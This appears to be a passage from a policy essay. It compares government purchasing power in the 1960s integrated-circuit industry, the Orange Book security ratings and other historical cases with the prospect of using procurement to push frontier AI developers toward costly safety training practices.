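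Critics of using government purchases to influence developers could support mandatory rules instead. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues that the United States should require frontier models to pass a safety check before public release, as it does for other products that can affect many people's health and safety. Such a rule would apply whether or not a developer sold anything to the government, so the government would not have to compensate developers through purchases. However, Sexton's check would concern the finished model, and a rule against scheming would also have to cover how the developer trained it. Congress would have to pass the law, and until it does, agencies could at least try purchasing conditions for practices that cost developers very little.

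## At what share have governments shaped what an industry builds?

Companies responded differently in two American cases where a government buyer wanted something that most other customers had not asked for. In the early 1960s the military and the space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies sold, and the industry developed around their orders. In the 1980s the Defense Department graded commercial computer systems for security and hoped that demand would lead computer makers to aim for the top grades, but few did.

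### Integrated circuits in the 1960s

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many transistors on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby demonstrated one at Texas Instruments in 1958. The company paid for his work itself, but it had military customers in mind.

Private customers were sceptical of integrated circuits. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. In *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper, Slomovic (1988) credits two government decisions with getting the chips into large-scale production. NASA announced in 1962 that it would use them in the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them to guide its Minuteman II missile.

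The economist John Tilton's yearly estimates of the government's purchases for 1962 to 1964 show how much the young industry depended on these customers.

| Year | All shipments | Shipments to the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
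| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

Government purchases grew every year, but the government's share fell because other buyers' purchases grew faster, from about $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968.

In the middle and late 1950s, the military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did, according to Slomovic. The historian Leslie Berlin says in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) that the Defense Department "was willing to pay almost anything for a lightweight, reliable circuit" because its rockets and missiles depended on such circuits.

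Large orders then brought the price down. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) put the average price of a chip at $20 in 1963 and projected $1 by 1970. Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* cites Tilton's estimate that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. At those rates, a 95% fall in cost takes 8 to 13 doublings. Government orders supplied most of the early volume, when each chip was most expensive to make and private customers were least interested.

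Suppliers also received payments as the work progressed, which gave them cash and reduced their risk, and military users told them in detail what went wrong. The military required a second company that could make an identical chip, so suppliers had to share designs and manufacturing know-how. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that the military provided "the market and the motivation" for suppliers to build up production. He was selling to the military at the time, but the shipment figures support his claim about the market.

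The military's requirements also made the chips better for other customers. It wanted circuits that were small, light and reliable and used little power. Computer makers needed reliability too, because machines with thousands of separate components failed too often, frequently at the connections between them. Once the price fell, they wanted the chips that the missile programme had paid to develop. No supplier had to give up commercial sales to win the military's business.

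### How the Pentagon lost its influence over chips

The military and aerospace share of all American semiconductor sales, a broader market than integrated circuits, fell from 50% in 1960 to 35% in 1968, about 25% in 1972 and 10% in 1979. Slomovic gives an estimate of 7% for the mid-1980s. These figures leave out chips that companies such as IBM made for their own use, so the true share was lower. Mowery notes that the military bought less than 10% of integrated circuits by the 1990s.

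Military and commercial chips diverged during the 1970s, as the share fell from about a quarter to a tenth. The military wanted chips that tolerated extreme temperatures and radiation, and suppliers that would keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. Commercial customers needed neither, and chipmakers designed for the larger commercial market. Military chips fell behind the best commercial ones.

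The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which paid companies to develop advanced military chips. Slomovic reports that officials justified it mainly by the loss of technological leadership and of the military's former leverage. They had planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years. According to Mowery, the programme took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives.

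Some chipmakers stayed out because they didn't want to specialise in military chips or accept security restrictions on selling the technology. Intel refused to take part and developed its own chip with more than a million transistors. The Pentagon also made little use of the chips it had funded. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving new circuit cards that used them, because weapons programme managers were reluctant to risk untried and expensive parts.

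Mowery concludes that defence officials' ability to influence the direction of the technology has "diminished considerably".

### The Orange Book

In the 1960s computers began serving many users at once, and the military worried that someone without clearance could reach classified files on a shared machine. It first paid for special secure systems, but in the late 1970s it decided to evaluate products that companies already sold instead.

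The Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book, in August 1983, and a centre within the National Security Agency (NSA) tested products against it. The main dividing line was grade B1. Below it, users could decide who saw their files, but from B1 upwards the system had to enforce access rules, so that a program handling secret data could not copy it into a file that an uncleared user could read.

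*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) gives the number of evaluations completed each year from 1984 to 1998. The totals below count some products more than once because vendors submitted successive versions.

| Grade | Main requirement added | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records what each user does and clears old data before reusing storage | 32 |
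| B1 | The system labels data by classification and enforces the rules | 28 |
| B2 | The design follows a clearly defined, formal security policy | 6 |
| B3 | The vendor gives a convincing argument that the design matches the policy | 5 |
| A1 | The vendor proves the match with approved software tools | 4 |

The officials who wrote the criteria expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then do the "real work" at B2 and above. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or above, and several of the 15 were new versions of the same two products.

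Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a major computer maker, began planning a secure system for its VAX machines in 1981 and had it in full customer trials by late 1989. DEC cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager who made the decision, said there was not enough of a market. By then the machine it ran on was slow and costly compared with newer models, and many customers had moved from shared computers to individual workstations. Honeywell did bring a system to market, the first to earn an A1 rating. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that it sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would add at most 5% to the market that B3 would reach, so the company aimed for B3.

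### Why the higher grades failed

Most participants blamed weak demand, and they had several explanations for it.

Commercial customers didn't want what the higher grades required. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about keeping it confidential, and few companies sorted their staff into clearance levels. Even the military found the rules awkward. In a Navy experiment with secure electronic messages, a system built on the standard security model was almost unusable.

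Agencies also bought ordinary products. The government had suggested that secure systems would find a strong market, but vendors complained that it didn't follow through. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* describes a sample of 30 requests for proposals that agencies issued in 1989. Only 13 specified a government security standard, and five had no security requirement. The Air Force dropped a C2 security requirement for personal computers because no available machines met it. One participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security and then waive or weaken the requirement.

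Testing made secure systems late to market. A product typically took a vendor three to six years to develop and release, and its rating often arrived after a newer version had replaced it. An evaluation could take years because evaluators asked for more documents than vendors had expected and interpreted the criteria as they went along. By then ordinary systems were cheaper and more modern, so agencies chose those, which kept sales of secure systems low and their prices high. Export controls on the most secure systems shrank the market further.

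Lipner concluded that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. He had worked for one of those vendors and had used poor sales to justify his own decision, but the National Academies reached a similar view while DEC's project was still recent. The Academies noted that vendors had little reason to produce systems for rating when a lack of ratings had not visibly hurt sales.

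The government's share of the computer market was probably well below 10% when the Orange Book came out. Mowery cites an estimate that federal agencies had no more than 10% of American computers in 1966, and private sales then grew for two decades. Only the part of government that handled classified data had much use for the Orange Book's higher grades.

### Where the Orange Book worked

The lower grades did better. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled sensitive information to use C2 systems by 1992. Most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features C2 required are common today. Lipner thinks it is unclear whether vendors would have added them without the requirement.

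Meeting C2 still reduced performance. IBM's security software received only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it didn't clear old data before reusing storage, a step IBM's engineers thought would slow the system down too much. A competing product, ACF2, did clear old data and earned a C2 rating at about the same time. A commercial company could evidently accept the slowdown, even though the government bought only a small part of its output.

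The government also succeeded with secure telephones, where it kept its promise to buy. The NSA ran a competition for the STU-III, a phone that encrypts calls. Three companies had products less than three years after winning their contracts, and the price of a secure connection fell from over $10,000 per unit to about $2,000. A secure phone can't protect a call unless the person at the other end has one too, so the Defense Department bought several thousand in 1990 and planned to lend most of them to its contractors. The STU-III was a separate product for people who needed secrecy, so it didn't make ordinary telephones worse.

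### Shares in other industries

The federal government bought about 80% of the American aerospace industry's output in 1967, according to *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1968*, the yearbook of the industry association AIA. A buyer with that share can largely specify the product.

A smaller government share can be enough when other customers want the same thing. In the 1950s IBM forecast that it would sell 250 units of its new computer, the 650, including 50 to the government. Those expected government sales, 20% of the total, influenced its decision to develop the machine fully, and it eventually sold 1,800.

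The Pentagon's influence over programming languages faded as the software market grew. When it was a very large customer for custom programs, it required the computers it bought to support COBOL, a language for business software, and COBOL spread widely. In the 1980s it wanted all defence software to use Ada, but by then the commercial software market was larger than the military one, and commercial developers ignored Ada.

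However, a buyer with a small share of sales can have a large effect on how much companies invent. *Guns and Butter* (2014), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, summarises a study by the economist Mirko Draca, who found that military procurement made up only 4% of companies' sales in the early Reagan years but led to 11.4% of their patenting. This doesn't show that companies would sell their other customers a worse product to please a small buyer.

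### Comparison with frontier AI

| Case | Government share of sales | Effect on the product for other customers | Did the government buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1962–1965 | 100%, falling to 72% | Better and cheaper | Yes, early and at high prices |
| Military chip programme, 1980s | About 7% to 10% | Little, since the chips were specialised | Slowly |
| Orange Book, grade C2 | Probably under 10% | Slightly slower, but more secure | Yes, after the 1987 policy |
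| Orange Book, grade B2 and above | Probably under 10% | Costlier and out of date | Rarely |
| Frontier AI with a costly training practice | About 0.3% for Anthropic and OpenAI | Less capable or later | No government has offered to |

Governments account for a far smaller share of sales in frontier AI than in any other case in the table. Even if they reached 10% of developers' revenue, their share would be about the same as the Pentagon's share of chip sales when it was already struggling to get the chips it wanted. The break-even formula suggests that a 10% share could offset an 11% loss of commercial sales, but the chip and computer companies usually served the larger commercial market.

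Like the higher Orange Book grades, a burdensome training practice would give most customers a product they like less. Keeping a model's reasoning readable is more like the C2 grade, because it has so far been a small burden for frontier developers, and a purchasing rule might stop them from gradually giving it up.

The Orange Book also shows the risk of relying on government promises to buy. AI developers already have reason to discount such promises, because the Pentagon initially committed little money under its 2025 agreements.

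The analogy with chips fails mainly because AI developers already have a large market. The whole chip market was worth $4 million in 1962, so a few government programmes could create it. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn that much roughly every 20 minutes, and it is too late for a government to be their first customer. Chips also needed support only until they were cheap enough for commercial buyers, while a training practice that permanently weakens a model would need support for as long as rivals avoided it. Early purchases could work as they did for chips if experience made the practice much less costly to apply, but nobody has shown that it would.

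The Orange Book comparison is imperfect too, and in some ways it makes the proposal look too promising. DEC could build its secure system as a separate product and lose only the development cost, whereas a practice that affects a developer's main model could reduce its sales everywhere. Evaluators could read design documents and test specific functions, which is easier than checking how a developer trained a model. Frontier developers also replace their models within months, much faster than vendors replaced operating systems in the 1980s.

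Agencies may find it easier to insist on a condition today than in the 1980s, when they waived security requirements partly because suitable products did not exist or were often years behind. The agencies that dropped Claude in 2026 could turn to rival models. If one leading developer adopted a costly training practice and stayed within a few months of the others, an agency would have much less reason to grant a waiver.
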